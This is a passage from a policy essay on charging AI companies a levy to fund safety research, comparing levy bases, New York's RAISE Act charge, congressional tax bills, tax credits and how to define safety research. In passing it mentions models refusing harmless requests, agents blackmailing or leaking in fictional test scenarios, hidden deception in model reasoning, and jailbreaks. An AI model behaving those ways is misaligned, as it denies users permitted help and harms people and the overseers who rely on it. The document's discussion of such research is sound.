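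Resolution makes a stronger argument for more money. AI developers can afford far more computing power and higher salaries than non-profits, so research on controlling AI may fall behind research on making it more powerful. Resolution's $160 million grant, about what OpenAI spends in 17 hours, is meant to narrow that gap.

Much more philanthropic money may be coming. Nan Ransohoff, who works at the payments company Stripe, estimated in May 2026 that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees would have about $370 billion to give away. If they gave away a tenth of that each year, and 5 per cent of it went to AI safety, the field would receive another $1.85 billion a year. That would double the highest estimate for 2026 without a levy.

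Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, already finds people scarcer than money. It closed one call for proposals because its staff did not have time to run it while also recruiting founders for new projects, according to its *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. Its *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* says that funders receive no promising applications for most of the work they want done. If a levy raised another $500 million tomorrow, its managers would compete for the same few grantmakers and founders, and might have to spend slowly, as UKRI has done with gambling research.

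Small projects can still run out of money while large funders look for ways to spend it. Reviewers at grantmaking.ai endorsed 58 proposals that they could not pay for. Funding these at the winners' average of about $30,000 each would have cost less than $1.8 million, a trivial sum for Coefficient Giving. The obstacle in this case was getting the money to the right people, and a levy would not remove it without more people to assess applications.

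The case for a levy now depends more on where the money comes from than on how much there is. Philanthropists can change their minds, and those who own shares in AI companies have a reason to avoid funding research that might hurt those companies. Income from a levy on revenue would also fall if the industry shrank, but revenue usually changes more slowly than share prices. Anthropic's shares fell below their offer price within a week of the listing, as Thomas Terrats reported in Fortune's *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?* (2026), though they have since recovered. An organisation such as METR, which turns down gifts from AI companies and their executives, might be able to accept levy money if a public body awarded it and no company could withdraw its contribution.

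## What to charge when the technology has many uses

To charge AI companies for safety research, a government first has to choose a levy base. A coal levy can be charged per tonne, and tonnage is a rough guide to danger because a mine that produces more coal usually has more workers underground and more dust in the air. AI has no such quantity, because a toxicologist and a poisoner can ask the same model the same question, use the same number of tokens and pay the same price.

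Several companies can also contribute to the same harm. A chipmaker sells processors to a cloud company, which rents them to a developer, which trains a model. A fourth company, the deployer, builds the model into a product such as a customer-service chatbot. If the chatbot reveals customers' bank details, the developer may have trained the model carelessly, or the deployer may have given it access to records it didn't need. A levy on one of these companies affects the others only by changing the prices they pay or receive.

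*34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) sorts the options by who would pay. Ten of the taxes fall on data centres, two on chips, three on data, ten on AI companies and their products, and four on employers that automate. The last five are general taxes, such as those on corporate income. A tax on profits would currently miss some of the main developers, since OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are not profitable.

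Electricity use is a sensible base for a levy to address local harms such as higher power bills, because meters already record it. Faivre and Cen report that Virginia's lawmakers have approved what appears to be the first American tax on data centres' electricity use. But electricity use is a very poor guide to whether a model could help someone make a weapon. For a levy that funds safety research, the more promising options are to charge for chips, training compute, tokens or revenue, or to charge each frontier developer a flat amount.

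### Chips

A few companies design most advanced AI chips, and every sale has an invoice, so a charge on chips would be easy to collect. Ramzanali lists two versions, a tax on computer equipment and a tariff or export fee on AI chips. Either would cover training and using models, including models that a developer never releases. But the same processor can forecast the weather, recommend videos or train a frontier model, so the charge would reflect the amount of computing more than the danger.

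Companies could avoid a levy on AI chips by building data centres abroad or keeping old chips for longer. Chipmakers could also redesign their products. After the United States restricted exports of its most powerful AI chips in 2022, Nvidia made slightly weaker versions for the Chinese market that fell below the limits. A levy that applied only above a certain performance level would encourage chipmakers to do the same.

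Income would also rise and fall with data-centre construction, and a pause in building would nearly empty the fund. Universities that study AI safety buy the same chips, so they would help to pay for their own grants unless the law exempted them.

### Training compute

Developers measure training compute in operations, which are simple calculations such as adding or multiplying two numbers. For the usual kind of language model, the total is approximately 6 × *N* × *D*, where *N* is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable values) and *D* is the number of tokens it learns from. A model with 1 trillion parameters that learns from 20 trillion tokens needs about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. An auditor could check that figure against the number of chips the developer used and how long they ran.

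A charge based on training compute comes closest to tracking the worst hazards. More training compute has generally produced more capable models, and a model has to be very capable to help design a pathogen or escape its developer's control. The link weakens as methods improve. If a new method halves the compute a model needs, the charge halves too, although the model is just as dangerous. Training compute is also a poor guide to everyday harms such as fraud and bad medical advice, which depend on who uses a model and for what.

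A developer can avoid the charge by training a model abroad and bringing it home, since the finished model is only a large file. It can also start from an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, or train a small model on a large one's answers, both of which take far less compute than training from scratch.

The charge would also discourage some useful work, because teaching a model to refuse dangerous requests takes compute too. Faivre and Cen warn that a levy on all training could push companies towards off-the-shelf models even when adapting one would serve them better.

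Economists have a broader objection to charging for chips or compute. *Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) draws on work by the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood, who favour taxing what people consume instead of what companies use to produce it. A charge on one input can make a company choose a more wasteful method. Suppose a developer can train equally good models by spending $100 million on compute, or $80 million on compute and $25 million on extra data. Without a charge, it chooses the first. A 30 per cent charge on compute raises the costs to $130 million and $129 million, so the developer switches to the second and uses $105 million of resources instead of $100 million. A charge on sales of the finished model would not favour either method.

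This is a good argument against a high tax on compute, but a weak one against a small levy. At 1 per cent, the two methods would cost $101 million and $105.8 million, so the developer would not switch. The argument also assumes that the charge is meant only to raise money. If training powerful models is itself dangerous, a government may want to make it more expensive.

### Tokens

Irwin and colleagues want governments to study a token tax, mainly to replace the income tax they would lose if AI took people's jobs. The tax would be a percentage of the customer's bill. The government where the customer lives would collect it, so developers could not avoid the tax by moving their data centres, and countries with no frontier developers would get some of the money.

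Token counts measure how much people use a model, so they track everyday harms better than training compute does. A token levy misses hazards from models that a developer keeps for its own use, unless it also covers internal tokens. Casar, a Democratic congressman who supports a token tax, argues that it is practical because AI companies already count usage to bill their largest customers.

Counting tokens is harder for a tax office than for a developer. Different models divide the same sentence into different numbers of tokens, and the number also varies by language. Some models produce reasoning that the customer never sees. Irwin and colleagues point out that a dishonest developer could report a high count to its customers and a low one to the government.

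They propose three stages of checks. First, the cloud company that runs the model would keep its own log for the tax office to compare with the developer's. If that failed, the tax office would charge a standard amount for each type of model, an idea they take from Norway's treatment of oil companies. As a last resort, auditors would inspect how the model produced its answers. The first two stages do not work reliably yet, so for now auditors would need the third, which developers are likely to resist to protect their trade secrets. The cloud company's log would also be a doubtful check where that company is itself the developer, as Google is.

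A levy on the amount billed avoids most of this, because ordinary sales records show what customers paid. Many people pay a monthly subscription that doesn't list tokens, and for them a token levy becomes a levy on revenue.

A company can avoid a token levy by running an open-weight model on its own machines, since nobody sells it any tokens. Irwin and colleagues suggest researching an international register of advanced chips and hardware that can report how it is used. Governments may have other reasons to want such a system, but it would involve far more monitoring than a small research levy justifies.

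They would also tax only sales to final consumers, so a developer would pay nothing on a chatbot sold to a business. This follows from the argument against taxing inputs, but it would exempt a large part of the industry's sales. Developers would have to work out whether a freelance translator was a consumer or a business. At the low rates needed for a research levy, taxing all sales is simpler and does little harm.

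A charge per token gives developers a reason to shorten answers and the reasoning that models write out before answering. Safety researchers read that reasoning for signs of deception. The effect would be tiny if the charge were a fraction of a cent per million tokens, but it might not be if the charge were 10 per cent of the bill.

### Revenue and flat charges

Revenue is the easiest base for a levy to check, because companies already keep audited accounts of it. But it roughly tracks how much people use and value AI, which is only loosely related to danger. A developer that uses a powerful model only for its own research earns nothing directly from it, and one that gives its model away may earn very little.

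Companies can reduce the charge by bundling AI with other products. Suppose a software company adds an AI assistant to its office programs and raises the price from $20 to $30 a month. A levy on AI revenue should cover the extra $10, but the company might claim that the assistant is worth $2 and the other $8 pays for improvements to the spreadsheet program. At a levy rate of 0.4 per cent, the company would save about 3 cents a month per customer, and the fund would lose 80 per cent of its income from that product.

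Faivre and Cen suggest counting revenue toward the levy if it comes from a product the company advertises as AI. This would catch some products that contain hardly any AI, but it would also discourage companies from exaggerating their use of AI.

A levy on revenue can also charge the same sale twice. If a deployer sells a service for $100 and pays a developer $40 for the model behind it, a levy of 0.4 per cent costs the deployer 40 cents and the developer 16 cents. A single company that did both jobs would pay only 40 cents, so the levy would give the two companies a reason to merge. The solution is to let the deployer deduct the $40 from its revenue, which cuts its levy to 24 cents and the total to 40 cents. Britain's gambling levy similarly lets companies deduct the winnings they pay out.

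A flat charge on every frontier developer is even simpler, because the government needs only a list of them. The bill doesn't grow when a developer trains a larger model or finds more customers, so the charge discourages neither. It tracks hazards only because the companies on the list build the most capable models. It mainly affects which companies become or remain frontier developers. A start-up close to the threshold would have a reason to stay below it, and two developers could halve their combined bill by merging.

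### Raising $500 million

An imaginary industry shows how much the choice matters. Its ten frontier developers include a large lab that earns $40 billion a year, which was OpenAI's rate in the third quarter of 2026, and a developer that releases open-weight models and earns $200 million a year from running them for customers. A small deployer spends $1 million a year on the large lab's model, or one 40,000th of the lab's revenue. Apart from the $40 billion, the figures are round numbers chosen for illustration. The last column shows what the deployer would pay if the lab passed its whole bill on to customers in higher prices.

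| Levy base | Industry total | Rate | Large lab | Open-weight developer | Small deployer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New AI chips | $400 billion | 0.125% | $75 million on $60 billion of chips | $1 million on $800 million of chips | $1,875 |
| Training compute | 10²⁸ operations | $5 million per 10²⁶ | $150 million on 3 × 10²⁷ | $25 million on 5 × 10²⁶ | $3,750 |
| Tokens | 100 quadrillion | 0.5 cents per million | $150 million on 30 quadrillion | $2.5 million on 0.5 quadrillion | $3,750 |
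| Revenue | $125 billion | 0.4% | $160 million on $40 billion | $0.8 million on $200 million | $4,000 |
| Flat charge | 10 developers | $50 million each | $50 million | $50 million | $1,250 |

The large lab could afford any of these. Even if OpenAI were the only company that paid, $500 million would be 1.25 per cent of its revenue at the third-quarter rate. The deployer would hardly notice an increase of at most 0.4 per cent in its AI costs.

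The open-weight developer's bill varies far more. It would owe 0.4 per cent of its revenue under a revenue levy, 12.5 per cent under a levy on training compute and 25 per cent under a flat charge. A charge of half a cent per million tokens would also take a larger share of its revenue than of the large lab's, because its tokens are cheaper. The charge is 1.25 per cent of the developer's price of 40 cents per million tokens, but less than 0.4 per cent of the lab's average price of $1.33.

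Exempting developers with little revenue would cost the fund $0.8 million under a revenue levy, but $25 million under a levy on training compute. The best reason for the exemption is that these developers can't afford the charge, not that their models are safe. A developer cannot recall an open-weight model after people have downloaded it, and users can remove its safeguards. But outside researchers can study such a model much more closely than one they can only use through a website.

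The deployer's share of the charge depends on how easily it could buy something else. In a competitive market, customers bear roughly *S* / (*S* + *D*) of a charge on sales, where a 1 per cent price rise would lead suppliers to increase output by *S* per cent and customers to cut purchases by *D* per cent. If *S* is 3 and *D* is 1, customers bear 75 per cent, and the deployer pays $3,000 of the $4,000 in the table. If good open-weight models make customers more willing to switch and *D* rises to 6, customers bear a third, and the deployer pays about $1,330. The formula is only a guide, because the frontier AI market has only a few large sellers.

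A lab is less likely to pass a flat charge on to the deployer, at least at first, because the charge doesn't raise the cost of serving one more customer. The lab's shareholders would probably bear most of the charge.

### New York's charge on large developers

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will require the largest developers to pay a charge from January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that earlier drafts lacked the charge and that California's similar law has none.

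The New York State Senate bill *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) uses two tests to decide who pays. The developer must have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning. The developer and its affiliates must also have had combined revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The bill covers models that companies develop, deploy or operate in New York, so a developer can't avoid paying by moving its headquarters. Releasing an open-weight model counts as deploying it, although collecting money from a foreign developer with no office in the state could be difficult.

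The law uses compute to determine which developers it covers. The state's Department of Financial Services must charge those developers "in pro rata shares" to cover the full cost of administering the law, but the law doesn't specify what the shares should be proportional to.

How the cost is divided could make a big difference to what each developer pays. Suppose the office that enforces the act costs $12 million a year and four developers have to pay. One belongs to a group with $360 billion in revenue, mostly from advertising, and the other three have $40 billion each. If they split the cost equally, each would pay $3 million. If they paid in proportion to total revenue, the advertising group would pay $9 million and the others $1 million each. If only AI revenue counted, the advertising group might pay the least. The office could settle the question by using its power to make rules under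 the act.

The department has some experience with such charges. Since 2022, state law has required it to bill licensed cryptocurrency businesses for the cost of regulating them, according to the *New York Codes, Rules and Regulations*.

A large developer may not operate a frontier model in New York without registering and paying its share. If it fails to pay on time, the office can add a penalty equal to the amount it owes, under *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*. Failing to register, or to correct false information, can cost another $1,000 a day, which is trivial for a company of this size, but losing access to customers in New York would matter much more.

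The charge is a regulatory fee, and the act does not mention research among its uses. The office must review reports of serious incidents and, from 2028, publish an annual report that includes any information it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models. It could perhaps pay for a study it needed for those tasks, but the act does not give it a research grant programme.

New York is paying for research separately. A new centre at Binghamton University has a $30 million gift from donors and $25 million from the state university system, according to EIN Presswire's *Independent AI Research Center Coming to SUNY Binghamton*. The centre will evaluate advanced AI systems and help the office review developers' safety plans, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, so donors and the public are funding some work that directly helps the regulator. If the office paid the centre for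 those reviews, the office could probably recover the cost from developers. To fund research more generally, the legislature would have to add research to the purposes of the charge.

### How American tobacco companies share a fee

Faivre and Cen cite the fees that tobacco companies pay to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as a precedent for AI. Congress created the fees in 2009, and since fiscal 2019 the law has set their total at $712 million a year. The government first divides this total among six kinds of product, including cigarettes, cigars and chewing tobacco, using sales volumes and federal tax rates. It then divides each product's portion among companies by market share. If cigarettes account for 85 per cent of the total, a company that sells 40 per cent of them owes about $242 million a year.

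Because the total is fixed, the regulator doesn't lose income when people smoke less. But the total doesn't rise with inflation, which has reduced its value by about a fifth since 2019.

The FDA may spend the fees only on activities related to regulating tobacco, but it has used them to fund university research centres and a long-running national study of tobacco users, both of which the National Institutes of Health helps to run. New York's law also limits its charge to the regulator's own work. The FDA needs evidence to justify the standards it sets for tobacco products, but New York's office mainly collects plans and incident reports, so it would find it harder to argue that research is part of its job.

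The list of six products also became outdated because it left out e-cigarettes, which were rare in America when Congress wrote the law. As vaping spread, companies that sold only e-cigarettes paid no fees, and the FDA regulated them with money from cigarette companies. A law that listed types of AI product would probably become outdated sooner.

For AI, the same method would mean setting a total of $500 million and dividing it among developers in proportion to their AI revenue. The large lab in the example has 32 per cent of that revenue, so it would owe the same $160 million at first. If the industry's revenue doubled, the rate would halve to 0.2 per cent. New York could combine the best features of the two laws by using training compute to decide who pays and AI revenue to decide how much.

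### Where the proposed taxes would send the money

Members of Congress proposed several AI taxes in 2026, and most would raise far more than a research levy. The table draws on Osmonbekov's *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (2026), CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* and The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders Unveils Plan for Public Ownership of AI*.

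| Proposal | Charge | Main use of the money |
|---|---|---|
| AI Tax and Work Protection Act (Casar, Foushee and Jacobs) | 2% of the value of tokens or 3% of AI revenue, whichever raises more; the rates rise with unemployment | Jobs in construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care |
| Make AI Work for Americans Act (Kelly) | 5% of digital advertising revenue, a tax on AI usage and 50% of excess profits | A fund that could retrain displaced workers, among other uses |
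| American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act (Sanders) | A one-time tax of 50% of the stock of AI companies with at least $200 million in annual revenue | Annual payments to the public |
| Wyden's proposal | An excise tax linked to AI data centres | Partly help for displaced workers |
| Warren's proposal | A tax based partly on data centres' energy use | Investment in workers |

None of these descriptions mentions safety research. The sponsors are mostly worried about jobs and the taxes that workers pay. According to Ramzanali, about three-quarters of federal revenue comes from taxes on labour, so replacing workers with AI could cause a large budget shortfall. Others would help people whose work AI companies have used. Faivre and Cen discuss using tax revenue for funds that compensate authors when developers train models on their books.

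Any of the proposals could pay for research if Congress set aside part of the money. In the imaginary industry, the 3 per cent tax on revenue would raise $3.75 billion a year, and about 13 per cent of that would provide the $500 million. Setting aside a small share of a large tax could be politically easier than creating a separate levy, but the share would be easier to cut unless the law earmarked it.

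The tax proposed by Casar and colleagues also has a useful safeguard, a token charge that replaces the revenue charge when it would be larger. A company that earns $100 million from AI would owe $3 million on revenue, so the token charge would apply only if its tokens were worth more than $150 million. That could happen if the company gave away AI services to sell advertisements or hid their price in a bundle. The bill also covers certain transactions with affiliated companies, which makes it harder to move revenue to a subsidiary.

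Sanders would address safety through control of the companies. A seven-member public commission would hold the shares and could vote to block decisions it considered harmful. But the fund would also give the public a stake in AI companies' success. Sanders estimates the fund would be worth $7 trillion and pay out 5 per cent a year, which is more than $1,000 per person. If a safety finding reduced the value of the shares by 10 per cent, each person would lose about $100 a year, and the commission might come under pressure to ignore such findings.

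The US Senate can pass tax measures by a simple majority through a process called budget reconciliation. Faivre and Cen count this as an advantage of taxes over other AI rules. A levy could probably use this route, but the rules for spending the money might not, because senators can object to provisions whose effect on the budget is merely incidental. Requirements for peer review or public reporting could need 60 votes, even if the charge needed only 51.

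### Objections to charging AI companies

Critics argue that AI taxes would slow innovation and drive companies abroad. Irwin and colleagues take this seriously, citing evidence that innovative companies tend to move to countries with lower tax rates, and that higher personal and corporate taxes reduce the number of patents.

That research is about taxes that take a large share of people's income or companies' profits, so it offers little evidence about a levy of 0.4 per cent of revenue. At that rate OpenAI would have owed $40 million for the third quarter of 2026, about 0.2 per cent of its costs. No company is likely to move its researchers and data centres to save so little. The objection is much stronger against taking half of a company's stock, or against a flat charge of $50 million on a developer that earns $200 million.

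A levy on sales within a country would give foreign rivals little advantage, because it charges domestic and foreign developers alike and exempts exports. It would still miss foreign open-weight models that customers run on their own machines, but their advantage would be only 0.4 per cent of the price. A levy on domestic chips or training would give foreign rivals more of an advantage, since it would charge only the companies that stayed in the country.

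Smaller countries also have to consider retaliation. The United States threatened tariffs against European countries whose digital services taxes fell mostly on American companies. Irwin and colleagues suggest that groups of countries act together, as the European Union did with its data protection and AI laws. A low levy for a specific purpose might provoke less anger than a tax that goes into the general budget, though a government that objects in principle may not care about the rate.

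Irwin and colleagues would consider waiting until AI profits reach "transformative levels" before phasing in a token tax, to protect innovation. Waiting makes sense for a tax that replaces lost income tax, because the government doesn't need the money until the income tax revenue disappears. It makes less sense for a levy that funds safety research, because that research has to come before the models it is meant to make safe.

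Faivre and Cen raise the more serious problem that AI companies may shape the tax to suit themselves. The companies are rich and know the technology, while the people a tax would help are scattered and have less influence. Exemptions for business customers, open-weight models or bundled products could each be reasonable, but lobbyists can try to widen any of them. A low rate with few exemptions is therefore harder to weaken than a high rate with many.

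They also warn that companies may treat a tax as payment for permission to cause harm. A research levy should therefore leave companies' other obligations unchanged. In New York, a developer that has paid its share must still publish its safety plan, follow it and report serious incidents within 72 hours.

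## What counts as safety research when the money is spent

A coal research fund can usually tell whether a project concerns safety. A stronger roof bolt makes a mine less likely to collapse, and nobody can use it to cause an explosion. In AI, the same study often makes a model both safer and more capable. Teaching a model to follow instructions more exactly makes it less likely to do something its user didn't want, but it also makes the model a better product and more useful to someone planning a crime. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) gives another example of AI systems that find flaws in software, which helps defenders repair the flaws and attackers exploit them.

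The word "safety" also covers cyberattacks, help with biological weapons, AI systems that escape human control and biased loan decisions, which all need different experts and experiments. According to *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), researchers in AI safety and AI ethics share terms such as "alignment" but differ in their motives and in what they study.

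### Three definitions and three hard cases

A fund could define safety research as research whose stated purpose is to make AI safer, research on a listed topic, or research that measurably improves safety more than capability. The table applies each definition to training from human feedback, interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its rules).

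| Research | Stated purpose | Listed topic | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training from human feedback | Qualifies if the applicant mentions safety | Qualifies as alignment | Doubtful, because people also prefer more capable models |
| Interpretability | Qualifies if the applicant mentions safety | Qualifies as transparency | Unknown, because there is no accepted test |
| Jailbreak resistance | Qualifies | Qualifies as security | Qualifies if the model still answers harmless questions |

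The first two definitions exclude almost nothing. A rule based on purpose is easy to apply and leaves room for unusual ideas, but any applicant can write a sentence that satisfies it. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) names grant applications as one reason researchers present capability work as safety work.

A list of topics is easier to check, but it goes out of date. Training from human feedback began partly as safety research and then became a standard step in making commercial chatbots. The number of papers on it and closely related methods rose from about 25 in 2021 to almost 1,800 in 2025. A fund that listed it as safety research in 2020 could now be paying for ordinary product development.

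### Measuring safety against capability

Ren and colleagues wanted to replace arguments about definitions with a measurement. They combined the results of 26 chat models on a dozen capability tests into one score per model, which captured about 71 per cent of the variation in the results. They then checked how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models matched their ranking by capability score. All the safety benchmarks were scored so that higher meant safer, so a negative correlation means that more capable models tended to do worse on safety.

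| What the benchmark rewarded | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Answers that people prefer | 0.62 to 0.79 |
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | 0.82 |
| Lack of bias (three main tests) | −0.37 to 0.33 |
| Resistance to jailbreaks | −0.43 to −0.28 |
| Not just agreeing with the user | −0.67 |
| Lack of knowledge useful for making weapons | −0.88 to −0.81 |

About half of the benchmarks tracked capability closely. This can help a funder decide what to support, because a problem that shrinks as models improve may need no grant, while one that grows with capability probably does. But whether a benchmark tracks capability can depend on the metric. Ren and colleagues tested two measures of how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. One had a correlation of 0.20 with accuracy and the other 0.96, so an applicant could pick whichever suited the application.

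Later studies make it harder to use such figures as a rule for grants. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that safety benchmarks with the same label often ranked the models differently. Accuracy on BBQ, often the only bias result that developers publish with a new model, correlated more closely with reasoning tests than with other bias tests. Desai and colleagues caution that weak agreement does not prove the benchmarks are bad, since a concept such as bias may have several unrelated parts.

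Researchers have found that models that refuse more harmful requests tend to refuse more harmless ones. A model that refused everything would get a perfect score for jailbreak resistance, so a funder would also have to measure how often models refuse harmless requests.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar weakness in a test that asks models to spot unsafe behaviour in records of AI agents. A program that always answered "unsafe" would have beaten five of the 21 models. The correlation with capability also depended on which models were included. For avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, it was −0.44 across 21 models and −0.16 across 40. For jailbreak resistance, it was 0.08 across 21 models and 0.34 across 41. Both changes could be due to chance, but that uncertainty is itself a problem for a fund that wants to set a cut-off.

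Even so, safety research can differ from capability research in its effects. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, concludes that training aimed at safety made agents much less vulnerable than would be expected from general progress alone.

A more basic problem is that a correlation across models describes a benchmark, but a funder needs to judge a project. The better test is to compare one model before and after applying a method. Suppose a new method cuts successful jailbreaks from 20 per cent to 5 per cent and leaves the maths score at 70. Another cuts them to 15 per cent and raises the maths score to 80. The first is clearly safety research, while the second is mostly a way to build a better model. But applicants ask for money before they have results, so a fund could use this test only for methods that already exist, or to decide whether to pay for the next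 stage of a project.

### How much spillover is too much

Some capability spillover is unavoidable, so a fund needs to know how much it can tolerate. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) models a fund that AI companies pay into when they share resources. The fund pays only for projects whose correlation with capability is below a set limit.

A simplified example shows the reasoning behind the limit. Suppose a dollar of pure safety research brings *a* units of protection, and a dollar that leaks into capability does *c* units of damage. If a share *s* of the money leaks, the fund does more good than harm only when *s* is below *a* / (*a* + *c*). With *a* at 3 and *c* at 1, the limit is 75 per cent. At 80 per cent leakage, each dollar brings 0.6 units of protection and does 0.8 of damage, so doubling the budget doubles the net damage. If *a* stays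 at 3 but each leaked dollar does 9 units of damage, the limit falls to 25 per cent.

Kapelko's full model also implies that a larger fund does not help above a critical level of leakage. However, it treats the correlation as the share of the money that leaks, and a benchmark correlation of 0.4 does not mean that 40 cents of each dollar went into capability. Kapelko also accepts that there is no agreed test for interpretability, which can help researchers detect jailbreaks or construct them.

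For now, a fund would have to rely partly on judgement. It could use a list of topics to decide who may apply, then ask each applicant what the results would let developers do that they cannot do now, and why developers would not pay for the work themselves. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) recommends that technical papers on alignment briefly assess whether the method would help malicious users. A fund could ask for the same assessment in applications, while applicants can still change the project.

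### A tax credit instead of a levy

The main rival to a levy is a tax credit for safety research inside companies, which already have the researchers, the compute and the unreleased models. The 25 per cent credit in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Security Tax Incentive* would last for ten years. Besides raising its spending each year and publishing its findings (with sensitive details removed), a company would have to maintain a public policy for managing the risks of its models. The Treasury and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the American tax authority, would run the scheme. The eight qualifying areas are:

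- AI security, meaning protection against attacks and unauthorised access;
- AI alignment;
- AI safety, meaning robustness and fail-safe mechanisms;
- transparency, including interpretability;
- AI governance;
- data privacy;
- bias and fairness;
- human-AI collaboration.

Research on "effective human-AI interaction" could include much of the work of designing a chatbot, but tests of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon have no obvious place on the list, though they might count as safety or governance. Small changes in wording also affect what qualifies. The proposal defines fairness research as work on discriminatory outcomes, while Haykel's *AI Security Tax Incentives*, an explanation of the scheme from the same organisation, defines it as ensuring that all users enjoy comparable benefits. Improving a chatbot's Portuguese would probably qualify only under Haykel's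 definition.

The formula multiplies qualifying spending by 25 per cent. In Haykel's example, a fictional developer called Matrix has pre-tax income of $1 billion and qualifying spending of $40 million, so the formula gives $10 million. Haykel treats this $10 million as untaxed income, which would save Matrix $2.1 million at the federal corporate tax rate of 21 per cent, or about 5 per cent of its qualifying spending. An ordinary credit would cut its tax bill by the full $10 million. Loss-making developers would get nothing from either version unless they could claim the credit in cash or sell it, which Haykel suggests as possibilities.

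The rule that spending must rise is a weak safeguard, because in Haykel's example the credit applies to all $40 million and not just to the increase. If Matrix spent $39 million the year before, an extra $1 million would earn it $10 million under an ordinary credit. It could reach that extra $1 million by reclassifying some product testing as safety research. It would also have a reason to raise its spending only slightly each year, because a large increase would set a higher bar for the next year. Paying the credit only on the increase would remove the windfall, though a company could still relabel work to create an increase.

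*Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future* (2025), by the legal scholars Eyal and Arbel, proposes a broader scheme that combines credits for safety research with credits for consumers who buy certified AI products, much like those for energy-efficient appliances. Companies that break the rules would face escalating tax penalties, and the money would go to public safety research. This funding would shrink as companies complied, just as South Africa's mining levy shrank when injuries fell. The IRS would use detailed company records, industry benchmarks and its experience with ordinary research credits to tell real safety work from relabelled work. The findings of Desai and Wang and their colleagues suggest that the benchmarks would be the weakest of these safeguards.

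### How companies relabel spending

The best evidence on relabelling comes from a Chinese programme that cuts the corporate tax rate for companies that spend enough of their revenue on research. After a 2008 reform, a large company had to spend 3 per cent of its sales on research, among other conditions, to pay 15 per cent tax instead of 25 per cent. *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) used tax records to study how manufacturers responded to the programme.

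Suppose a company has sales of 1 billion yuan and taxable profits of 100 million, and spends 25 million on research, which is 5 million too little to qualify for a lower tax rate. If it reclassifies 5 million of office costs as research, its tax bill falls from 25 million to 15 million, although it has done no more research.

Chen and colleagues found that unusually many companies reported research spending just above the threshold. Chinese accounts record research as a type of administrative expense, and other administrative expenses dropped sharply at the same point. They estimated that 24.2 per cent of reported research spending was other expenses relabelled as research. The programme also produced some real research.

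Britain has had similar trouble with its tax relief for research. The tax authority, HMRC, used to estimate that error and fraud took 3.6 per cent of the money. After it began checking claims at random, it raised the estimate for 2020–21 to 16.7 per cent, or £1.13 billion, according to ICAEW, a professional body for accountants. A quarter of the claims it checked involved no qualifying research. Fewer than a tenth showed signs of fraud, so most of the problem was probably carelessness or wishful thinking about what counts as research.

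Stricter checks seem to have reduced fraud and error in R&D claims. The rate fell from 17.6 per cent in 2021–22 to 9.9 per cent a year later, according to Bloomberg Tax's *UK Sees Drop in R&D Credit Fraud, Rising Large Businesses Risks* (2025). The accountancy firm BDO, in *Is HMRC's progress in tackling fraud and error in R&D claims actually a success?*, puts it at 5.9 per cent for 2024–25, which was still £481 million.

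These figures don't predict how much frontier developers would relabel, because there are only a few such developers and a tax authority could audit every claim. Chen and colleagues found that a threshold can work better than an ordinary credit when relabelling is common, because inspectors can concentrate on fewer companies. But while the Chinese inspectors had to tell research from office costs, inspectors of AI developers would have to tell safety research from other research done by the same engineers on the same chips, and the engineers themselves might disagree about which is which.

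### Does an outside fund avoid the problem?

A levy paid into an outside fund removes a company's reason to relabel other work as safety research, as long as the law doesn't let it deduct its own safety spending from the levy. Applicants to the fund then have a reason to relabel their work. A university team that wants to make models reason better can describe its project as making their reasoning easier to monitor, and the grant panel has to decide whether to believe it.

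The panel is still better placed than a tax inspector. It can reject a doubtful project in favour of a better one, while an inspector has to accept any claim that meets the legal definition. Its members know the field, and if it publishes its awards, unsuccessful applicants have a reason to point out the bad ones. The fund's limited budget also caps the waste. If a quarter of a $100 million fund went to relabelled projects, it would waste $25 million, whereas the cost of a tax credit rises with every dollar that companies claim.

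Panels can also be biased by reputation. Ren and colleagues observe that people often accept work as safety research because a well-known safety researcher or team produced it. A panel could reduce this bias by hiding applicants' names when it judges whether a project is eligible, and revealing them only when it judges whether the team can do the work.

An outside fund also has less access to unreleased models, which is the strongest argument for a credit. A levy law could require the companies that pay to give grant holders secure access to their models. The companies would probably find this a greater burden than the levy, because of the staff time and worry involved.

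### Dividing one fund among several hazards

Even a perfect definition of safety research would not settle how much to spend on each hazard. Dividing the money in proportion to expected harm, which is the probability of a disaster multiplied by the damage it would do, ignores how much the research can achieve. A terrible hazard may have few useful research projects, while a smaller one may have a cheap solution that nobody has paid for.

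Suppose a fund has $60 million for research on two hazards (all figures here are invented). Biological misuse has a 0.1 per cent chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage, so its expected harm is $1 billion a year. Cyberattacks have a 10 per cent chance each year of causing $2 billion of damage, so their expected harm is $200 million a year. Dividing the money in proportion to expected harm gives $50 million to biological misuse and $10 million to cyberattacks. The table shows how much expected harm each successive $10 million of research would prevent.

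| Spending on the hazard | Biological misuse | Cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| First $10 million | $30 million | $60 million |
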